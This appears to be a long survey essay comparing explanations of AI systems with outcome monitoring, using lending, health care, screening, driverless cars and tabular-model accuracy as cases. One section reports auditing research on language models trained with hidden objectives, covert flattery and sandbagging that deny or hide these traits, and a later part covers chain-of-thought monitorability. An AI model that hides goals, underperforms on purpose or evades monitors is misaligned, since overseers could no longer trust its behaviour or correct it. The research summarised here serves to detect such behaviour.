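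Roger Peng, a statistician, replied to Norvig within weeks in *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (Peng, 2017). He accepted that people's explanations may differ from how they actually decide, but objected to treating machines the same way. He asked why we shouldn't use a second, more explainable model instead of the first if it can predict the outcome and is only slightly less accurate. This is a good question about a surrogate that imitates the whole black box. It is a weaker objection to the system Norvig described, which might produce a plausible sentence about each decision without being able to make decisions itself. It is also weaker against a local surrogate, which may fit one applicant well and be useless for the next.

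Peng's second objection was that society knew how to hold people accountable for their decisions but had not agreed on who was responsible for a machine's, whether the company that sells it, its developers or the data scientists who built the model. The law has since assigned some of this responsibility, for example by requiring lenders to explain automated decisions, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2017. But an unreliable explanation from a person can still be worth more than an equally unreliable one from software, because the person can be questioned further and disciplined for lying.

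Peng took Norvig's remarks to imply that people learn nothing from machine-learning models about the data or the process that produced it. Norvig did not say this, and the antibiotic and chess studies show that people can learn from such models. But in both studies researchers had to do more than check outputs, which supports Peng's underlying point that discovery requires more than monitoring.

### Expert verification in place of explanations for users

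In the most recent version of the critics' case, a 2026 paper, Afroogh and colleagues reject post hoc explanations meant to give end users, including doctors and other experts outside AI, the right amount of trust in a complex model. They still support explanations for another audience. They say that a faithful account of a deep network is too complicated for end users, and that an account simple enough for them to understand leaves out too much or misrepresents the model.

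Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing these explanations with verification. Qualified experts in the relevant field would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it for use. Users would rely on the certificate, much as patients rely on a regulator's approval of paracetamol, even though scientists still don't completely understand how the drug works. Afroogh and colleagues call this the pragmatic level. At what they call the epistemic level, researchers would still study the insides of models, and developers would keep technical interpretability to analyse and debug them.

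The proposal avoids the most obvious flaw in the four-premise argument because it does not treat assurance as the only thing people want. It also keeps the tools that experts might use to find faults nobody had thought to test for. It fits medicine best, because medicine already has licensing bodies and clinical trials, and patients seldom want to contest the calculation behind a diagnosis.

For end users, though, the first premise matters again. Afroogh and colleagues write that if a system were 100% accurate in every scenario, nobody would need explanations in practice. Yet an applicant whom a perfect model correctly refused would still benefit from knowing what to change. Counterfactual explanations also weaken their dilemma. Such an explanation is simple enough for almost any reader and leaves out most of the model, but it can still be true, and the applicant can act on it. The applicant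 could learn from it that paying off 16 thousand of debt would have been enough, which a certificate that the bank's model generally works would not show.

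## How much output monitoring can establish

Suppose a bank has decided on 1,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B. It approved 350 people in group A and 250 in group B, and 30 of the 600 borrowers defaulted. Anyone with these records can calculate approval rates of 70% and 50% and a default rate of 5%. As Norvig pointed out, nobody could find a pattern like the gap in approvals by looking at a single decision.

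The records don't show why the gap exists. People in group B may have lower incomes, or the bank's model may penalise something that is common in group B but has little to do with repayment. The records also don't show how many of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. If all of them would have, the bank was right only about the 570 borrowers who repaid. If none would have, it was also right about the 400 it refused, which makes 970 people in total. Its accuracy is therefore between 57% and 97%, and keeping the same records for another ten years would not narrow that range.

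### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a label is the true outcome of a case, and here people's earlier decisions determine which labels exist. The paper's main example is bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether the defendant fails to return.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI would have refused applicants the loan officers approved, its judgment was easy to check against repayment records. When it would have approved applicants the officers refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. A lender that hopes to widen access to credit therefore lacks evidence about the people it would newly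 serve.

Suppose a new model would approve 80 of the bank's 400 refused applicants and agree with every other decision. If all 80 would repay, the new model makes 80 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants. If all 80 would default, it makes 80 more. D'Amour gives the general formula, which comes from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues:

width of the range = (1 + ℓ) × Pr(officer refuses and model approves)

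Here ℓ is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, on a scale where a default costs 1. With equal costs (ℓ = 1) and a probability of 0.08, the width is 0.16, which matches the range from 8 points better to 8 points worse.

A randomised trial can do better if it compares two ways of making real decisions. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers working alone, who approve 600 and see 30 defaults, and another 1,000 to officers with AI advice, who approve 650 and see 35 defaults. The officers working alone made 570 good loans and the others made 615. Both groups of applicants should contain about the same number of people who would repay, so the officers with AI advice turned away about 45 fewer of them but had five more defaults. The bank now knows which procedure is better, although it still doesn't know how many good applicants officers refuse under either one.

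To find out how many rejected applicants would repay, the bank could lend to a random sample of them. If it lent to 40 of the 400 and 8 defaulted, it could estimate that about 320 of the 400 would repay. With so small a sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 260 to 360.

Differences between officers can also supply missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses them in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient officer approves 80 of 100 applicants and a strict one approves 60 of 100. The analyst has the model rank the lenient officer's 80 borrowers by risk and removes the 20 riskiest. The remaining 60 all have known outcomes, so the analyst can compare their defaults with those of the strict officer's 60. The comparison is fair only if both officers see similar applicants, and it provides no information about the 20 people the lenient officer refused. In *Building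 Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes. This let them build algorithms that predicted misconduct more accurately and removed the racial discrimination they had measured.

A cheaper option is to train a second model on approved borrowers and use it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. This can work if the bank recorded everything that influenced its officers, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. But officers may have noticed something they didn't write down, such as an evasive answer in an interview. Refused applicants would then differ from approved ones with identical records. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible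 answers from the data.

### Comparing groups

Missing outcomes also make it hard to judge whether the bank treats the two groups fairly. Suppose 20 of the defaults were in group A and 10 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 350 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 20 (5.7%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Borrowers who repaid | 330 | 240 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 0 to 150 | 0 to 250 |
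| Share of all reliable applicants whom the bank approved | 69% to 100% | 49% to 100% |

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a lender can measure the gap in approval rates directly, because the gap doesn't depend on repayment. The measure in the last row does depend on repayment, and its ranges overlap so much that the bank could be treating either group worse. Testing only on approved applicants doesn't avoid the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have found such tests systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for all applicants.

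An auditor can't reliably get around this by comparing default rates among borrowers. Fewer borrowers defaulted in group B, which suggests that the bank demanded more of them, but a single standard could produce the same figures. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose risk of default is 10% or less. In each group, 150 borrowers have almost no risk, while the other 200 in group A and 100 in group B have a risk of 10%. The expected defaults are then 20 and 10, although the bank applied the same limit to everyone. Default rates can mislead because they average over all borrowers, including many safe ones, while the bank's standard shows only in borderline cases.

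Even complete outcome data might not reveal the cause of a gap between groups. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot distinguish a real difference between groups from a bias in how people recorded the outcomes. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, a model that misses the same cases will look accurate when checked against their diagnoses. An auditor needs other evidence, such as another measure of health or an experiment.

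### A bias that outcomes revealed

One of the strongest cases for monitoring comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used algorithm with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Selecting equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

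They found the bias without explaining any of the algorithm's scores. Explanations could easily have missed it, because the algorithm did not use race. Attributions for an individual patient would probably have listed diagnoses, medicines and past costs, which all look like reasonable signs of medical need.

But the audit found the bias only because it checked the right outcome, patients' health. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and by that measure it looked fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Someone who monitored only costs, which the industry treated as the measure of accuracy, would have approved the algorithm. The two measures gave different results because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

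Obermeyer and colleagues could identify this cause because they knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. They write that without such information, outside researchers can only guess at the mechanism. They then tested the cause by training new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Here, knowing the training target, which the developers could have published in one sentence, was more useful than an account of the algorithm's calculations would have been.

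The hospital's doctors could also enrol patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Failures that have not happened yet

A record without failures can look more reassuring than it should. If a fault has probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

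(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) credits it to the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications. In several published series of keyhole operations, no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Those records were still compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

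Showing that a system fails in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 cases takes 30,000 cases without a failure. A bank that checks 1,000 decisions a month would need two and a half years. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases. If 1% of applicants are recent immigrants, the 30,000 cases include only 300 of them, and finding no failures among those 300 shows only that the system's failure rate for recent immigrants is below about 1%.

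A short record of predictions establishes very little about a model's accuracy. In Nigam Shah's example from Stanford HAI, a model gets nine out of ten predictions right, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to almost 100%. A hospital would need a much longer record before relying on the model.

Reading a model can sometimes prove things about it that no number of test cases could. In the bank's original formula, the weight for income is positive, so a higher income can never lower anyone's score if the other inputs stay the same. An auditor who saw only outputs could test this on a million applications and still have no proof that it holds for the next one. Interpretable models and mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour can provide this kind of guarantee, but a heat map for one image cannot guarantee how the model will treat other images.

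### Records strong enough to rely on

Breast screening provides better evidence than lending because a woman whom radiologists clear can still receive a cancer diagnosis later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and it marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

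The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial set out to show that screening with AI was at most 20% worse on this measure. The confidence interval, from 35% better to 18% worse, just met that standard.

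Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening (338 instead of 262), but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the extra cancers may also have been growing so slowly that they would have appeared much later or never, and two years of follow-up is too short to show whether finding them early helped. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants studies of later screening rounds partly for this reason.

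Even this evidence took almost five years to produce, from the start of enrolment in April 2021 to the publication of the main result in January 2026. The trial covered one AI system and one type of mammography machine, used by fairly experienced radiologists in one country, so Lång asks for continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes adopt AI. The AI also marked suspicious areas, which showed radiologists where to look, so the trial didn't test outputs without any explanation. It tested the whole procedure, including how radiologists responded to the marks, and a hospital needs to know how that whole procedure performs before adopting it.

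Driverless taxis produce outcomes much faster. Waymo, the company with the longest public record, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. The human figure includes a correction of uncertain size for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

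An outside comparison supports the main result. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Without relying on any explanation of how the software drives, they found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

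Deaths are so rare that even this record is short for measuring their rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's entire driverless record is slightly shorter than that, and the company changed its software many times along the way.

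In mathematics, checking a single output can be enough to establish that it is correct. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The check doesn't depend on Claude's reliability, so the proof would be correct even if Claude had produced a thousand wrong ones first.

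People have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is tiny compared with the proof. Understanding the proof is a separate task, because certification establishes that the hypothesis is true but not which ideas make it true or whether those ideas would solve other problems. A 76,000-line version, posted on 25 November, gives mathematicians much less to read.

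### New hospitals and new roads

Test results apply to conditions like those of the test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built models that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way and found that their performance dropped sharply on X-rays from other hospitals. Developers had often taken their COVID images from one source and their healthy images from another, so a model could succeed by recognising the source. Test images from the same collections contained the same clues, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

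Testing at another hospital exposed this failure, which supports the critics of explanation. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed, for example, a model that relies on the patient's position may do well at every hospital that tests it. It would still fail on patients well enough to stand. An explanation might reveal the shortcut earlier, as heat maps did with the horse pictures.

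A model's poor performance can go unnoticed when nobody outside the developer checks its outputs. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by a medical records software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) examined its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level they studied, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It still produced alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

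Outcomes alone showed that the model performed badly, so this case is evidence against the hospitals' practice, not against monitoring. Any hospital with enough patients could have made the same comparison before relying on the alerts. Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on a model's advice. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful alert may look like a false alarm in the records. The same problem arose with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, because good care had changed the outcomes the model learned from.

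Waymo's freeway service failed in a way its crash statistics could not have revealed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities. The company says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so none of these incidents would count as a crash. The human crash rates it uses for comparison also exclude freeways.

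Regulators discovered the problem by instead monitoring where the cars went. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and corrective measures, and Waymo had gradually resumed the rides from late July. Monitoring therefore detected the fault and later showed that the repair had not worked. But engineers can't design a better repair from monitoring alone, because they have to find out why the cars misjudge a closed road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Repairs add to this difficulty, because every substantial change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

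### Audits of language models

A loan model takes a few numbers and returns a score, so a tester can cover most realistic cases. A language model can take any text, and its users will send requests that no tester has imagined. It may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that auditors therefore need more than the ability to submit inputs and read outputs.

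Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to secretly aim for whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would reward, even when users didn't want it. They first taught it a list of invented flaws in those systems, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws on the list that it had not been trained to exploit.

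Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it. The result is clear, but it depends on one team's failure. The successful teams also combined several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and designed prompts. Access to the data may have mattered more than any explanation of the network, as in the study of the health algorithm.

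Later experiments had mixed results. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used another language model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the agent, because it failed to use that evidence well. The results also depended heavily on the method used to train in the hidden behaviour.

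Outputs are least informative when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had one team train models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify those models. Output tests failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internals were more promising but still unreliable. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

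Internal access seems to help most when an auditor has some idea of what to look for, or can trace a strange behaviour back to its training data. The experiments give good reasons to combine explanations with tests of outputs, particularly for models that may behave differently under test, but they don't show that explanations can replace those tests. A model's written reasoning offers a middle option, because an auditor can read it without access to the weights. However, in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

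### When monitoring is enough

Monitoring can assure people of a system's quality only if three conditions hold, and few uses meet all three. First, outcomes have to arrive promptly and for every kind of case, including the cases the system rejects. Second, future cases have to resemble past ones, and the system itself must not change much. Third, errors have to be tolerable, because people learn about a fault from monitoring only after it has occurred, and a rare fault may take thousands of cases to appear.

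| Use | Outcomes | Stability | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting post by postcode | Quick, because misdirected letters come back | High | A delayed letter |
| Flagging card payments as possible fraud | Quick for flagged payments, slower for missed fraud | Low, because criminals adapt | A short interruption or a disputed charge |
| Breast screening with AI | Mostly within two years | High until the software or equipment changes | Serious, but radiologists also read the images |
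| Driverless taxis on city streets | Immediate for crashes | Interrupted by software updates | Serious, but less frequent than with human drivers |
| Loan decisions | Slow for borrowers, absent for refused applicants | Low when the economy changes | A loss for the bank, or a reliable applicant without a loan |

Post sorting meets every condition, and an explanation of how the software reads a handwritten 7 would add little for anyone except its developers. Card fraud is unstable, but a bank learns which payments were fraudulent soon enough to notice when criminals change their methods. Quick outcomes can therefore partly make up for changing conditions, but not for irreversible errors, so a driverless car needs extensive testing with a safety driver before it drives on its own.

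Calling errors "tolerable" is a judgement about who suffers from them. D'Amour observes that defaults mostly hurt the lender, who can see them, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt applicants and go unseen. A bank that monitors only its losses will find its model satisfactory even if the model turns away hundreds of people who would have repaid.

A bank can bring its loan decisions closer to meeting the conditions by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, comparing approvals and repayments across groups, and repeating its tests whenever the model changes or the economy turns down. It would then have a fair estimate of how many reliable applicants it turns away. Those applicants would still have a claim to the reasons for their refusal, and the engineers would still have to find out what the model gets wrong about people like them.

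## What explanations cost in accuracy, speed and money

The critics' fourth premise is that explanations have drawbacks. In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada say that explainable systems take considerable resources to develop, and more resources each time someone questions them in use. Other critics add that explanations make systems less accurate and reveal secrets. These drawbacks affect different people, and the evidence for some drawbacks is much better than for others.

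| Cost | Who mostly bears it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy, if an interpretable model replaces a black box | The system's owner and the people it decides about | Many measurements, mostly on tables of data |
| Computing time | Whoever runs the system | Easy to calculate or measure |
| Time of analysts and users | Their employers | A few timed experiments with users, almost nothing on analysts |
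| Disclosure to rivals and to people who game the system | The system's owner | Mostly examples and assertion |

### Three warnings from 2018

David Weinberger, a senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in a Wired op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, that making AI explainable can make it less accurate. Quartz quotes a longer version, in which he argues that people build models by cutting the variables down to a set small enough to understand, while machine learning can build models that work but are too complex to understand. In his view, simplifying those models would remove what made them useful. He would instead have society decide what each system should optimise, for example whether a self-driving car should put speed or safety first.

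Such decisions are often hard to get. In *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, written for Brookings in 2020, the economist Diane Coyle points out that many policies are compromises between people with different goals, so their aims often stay vague. An algorithm needs a clear goal. Her example is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. Coyle concludes that explainability can't solve this problem, but Weinberger's proposal can't either if nobody will state the goal.

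Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Wired in December 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He said that people can't explain most of what they do, and that they make up a story when asked. He wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance. In 2020 he asked whether a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate should be illegal if a human surgeon cures 80%. But measuring how much an explanation requirement would lower the cure rate means comparing the black box with the best explainable machine, rather than with a human surgeon.

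New and Castro (2018), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the policy version of this argument. Their *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* calls a requirement for explainability essentially "a mandate to use less-effective AI". They think it would effectively ban the best systems where any loss of accuracy would be too dangerous, as in self-driving cars. They accept that research might remove the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that transparency will probably be important in criminal justice, where the authorities lose little by making mistakes. R Street Institute's *How (and how not) to fix AI* also makes an exception for criminal justice. In later comments on AI audits, the Center for Data Innovation (2023) asked only for a balance between accuracy and explainability.

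All three warnings served the interests of companies that sell complex models. Hinton worked for Google, which had bought his company in 2013, until he left in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Weinberger became a part-time writer-in-residence at Google a few months after his op-ed. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives money from technology companies. Castro warned in the foundation's announcement of the report that overregulation could limit innovation (ITIF, 2018). These ties don't make the claims wrong, but they are a reason to check them.

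The warnings about accuracy apply only if someone has to replace a black box with an interpretable model. Adding Shapley values or a counterfactual to the bank's model changes none of its decisions, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy. The EU and US rules on credit refusals require information about a decision but don't prescribe a type of model. However, the explanations a bank adds to a black box may be unfaithful to how the model works, so an engineer or regulator who needs a complete and exact account may still insist on an interpretable model.

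### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

DARPA's call for proposals for its explainable AI programme included a chart of learning methods in which accuracy fell as explainability rose. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Drawing it from real data would also require choosing which methods to compare, and Rudin doubts that it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree program with a 2018 neural network.

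Rudin's main objection to the chart is that it assumes a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at their results, correct the data and try again, which is easier with a model they can read. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were simple ones.

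Rudin also compares COMPAS, the secret score for reoffending, with three if-then rules that use only age, sex and number of past offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two were about equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. A complex model can therefore be less accurate in use than in testing.

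Rudin develops interpretable models herself, so her examples also need checking. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, offer a theoretical reason to expect more cases like these. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

If the best loan model misclassifies 10% of applicants and ε is half a percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 10.5% or fewer. When many different models are this accurate, a simple one may be among them. Semenova and colleagues prove that the set will include a simple model under certain assumptions, roughly that it is large enough and that simple models lie close to the complex ones.

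An analyst can get a hint before searching. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest running several very different algorithms on the data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. This is a rule of thumb based on a correlation, and the simple model may still be hard to find. Rudin's search method minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

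where λ is the price of complexity. With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error on the training data by at least one percentage point.

By contrast, Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* proves, within a formal framework, that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The two results are compatible because the improvement could be too small to matter, so its size has to be measured for each use.

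In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and explainability on two public datasets. One had 1,044 records of Portuguese students, and the task was to predict who would fail. The other had 21,613 house sales near Seattle, and the task was to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. They assumed that the school could tutor a quarter of the students and the assessors could visit a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision in the top quarter, the share of the highest-scoring cases that the model classified correctly.

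| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

For the houses, the black box was clearly better at the task the assessors needed it for, even though the interpretable models were almost as accurate overall. If the assessors visited 5,400 houses, a gap of seven points would mean about 380 more wasted visits. This difference barely affects overall accuracy because most houses are easy to classify, and a model that always gave the more common answer would already score 0.75. A bank that wants to know what it would lose by using an interpretable model should therefore compare models on the applicants near its approval line.

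Bell and colleagues also asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. They did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many assumed that the first question in a decision tree was the most important one, which it often wasn't. Choosing an interpretable model may thus reduce accuracy without helping its users. But the tasks didn't test whether an engineer could find a fault in the model, as the readable asthma rule made possible.

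*XNNTab* (2025) makes a wider comparison across seven datasets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. XGBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, beat the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree on every dataset, by between 0.015 and 0.19. The paper's own model, also called XNNTab, is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to turn its internal activity into readable features. It came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and fell 0.064 behind on the seventh. The paper describes the model as fully interpretable, but a loan officer would find it much harder to follow than a short formula.

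Additive models, such as the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients, fall between these extremes. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones, but lose accuracy where many features interact. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that versions built from neural networks often perform worse than XGBoost. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

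For records such as loan applications, with a few dozen meaningful columns, an interpretable model can therefore often match a black box or come very close. For raw images, sound and text, making a model interpretable usually does reduce its accuracy. Rudin notes that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having a network compare parts of a picture with stored examples. But a deep network still computes how similar they are. Nobody has an interpretable model that writes text or software nearly as well as a large language model, so Weinberger's argument is much stronger for those tasks than for credit scoring.

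Rudin proposes that companies introducing a black-box model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That would replace general claims about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with a figure for each product.

### The computing cost of an explanation

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of inputs, with each input set to either its real or its average value. With 30 inputs, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. If each run takes a thousandth of a second, explaining one applicant's score would take more than 12 days. With 40 inputs, it would take about 35 years.

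Sampling makes this manageable. The software picks a random order, switches the inputs one at a time from their average values to their real values, and records how much each switch changes the score. One order takes about 30 scores and gives a rough estimate for every input. A thousand orders take about 30,000 scores, or half a minute at the same speed.

In the loan formula with the extra penalty, debt contributes −0.5 if it switches before employment and −0.8 if it switches after, so estimates from a single order vary around the true −0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging over m orders gives a standard error of 0.15/√m, which is 0.015 for 100 orders and about 0.005 for 1,000. Halving the error always takes four times as much computing.

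For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids sampling. A tree reaches each of its final answers by testing only a few inputs, and the others can't affect that answer. TreeSHAP therefore follows each path and keeps count of the combinations of inputs on it, without listing them all. The work grows with

number of trees × final answers per tree × depth²

For 100 trees, each with 64 final answers and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps. Trying every combination of 30 inputs would take about 7 trillion steps. Heat maps for neural networks also take little computation, because many need only one extra pass through the network.

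Interpretable models can take more computing to train, but they need no separate computation to explain each prediction. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very simple models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra time is needed only once per training run and can be short, as the search for the three reoffending rules took less than a minute. For a bank with a few thousand applicants a month, neither longer training nor the computing needed for separate explanations is a serious argument against explanations.

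### The price of written reasoning

Written reasoning takes more time and money because the model produces it word by word. If a language model writes 2,000 words of reasoning before a 200-word answer, it produces 11 times as much text as the answer alone. At 100 words a second, the user waits an extra 20 seconds.

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), researchers at the Wharton School measured how much longer models take to respond when asked to think step by step. Models that normally answer directly took between 35% and 600% longer. Models that already reasoned before answering took 20% to 80% longer, with little or no gain in accuracy.

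Developers have models write out their reasoning mostly because it improves the answers, so only part of this cost belongs to explanation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, isolates that part. A developer can often reach the same level of ability with a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor but takes more computing in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". For example, if the smaller model cost a fifth as much per word but wrote ten times as many words, the developer would pay twice as much for its reasoning. The real figure depends on the pair of models.

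The paper behind that page, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use did not make it materially harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that letting a model use longer texts during training could improve its performance but reduce the gains in monitorability, so a developer who wanted readable reasoning might have to accept a weaker model. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding about longer reasoning, which concerns how long a finished model reasons rather than how developers train it.

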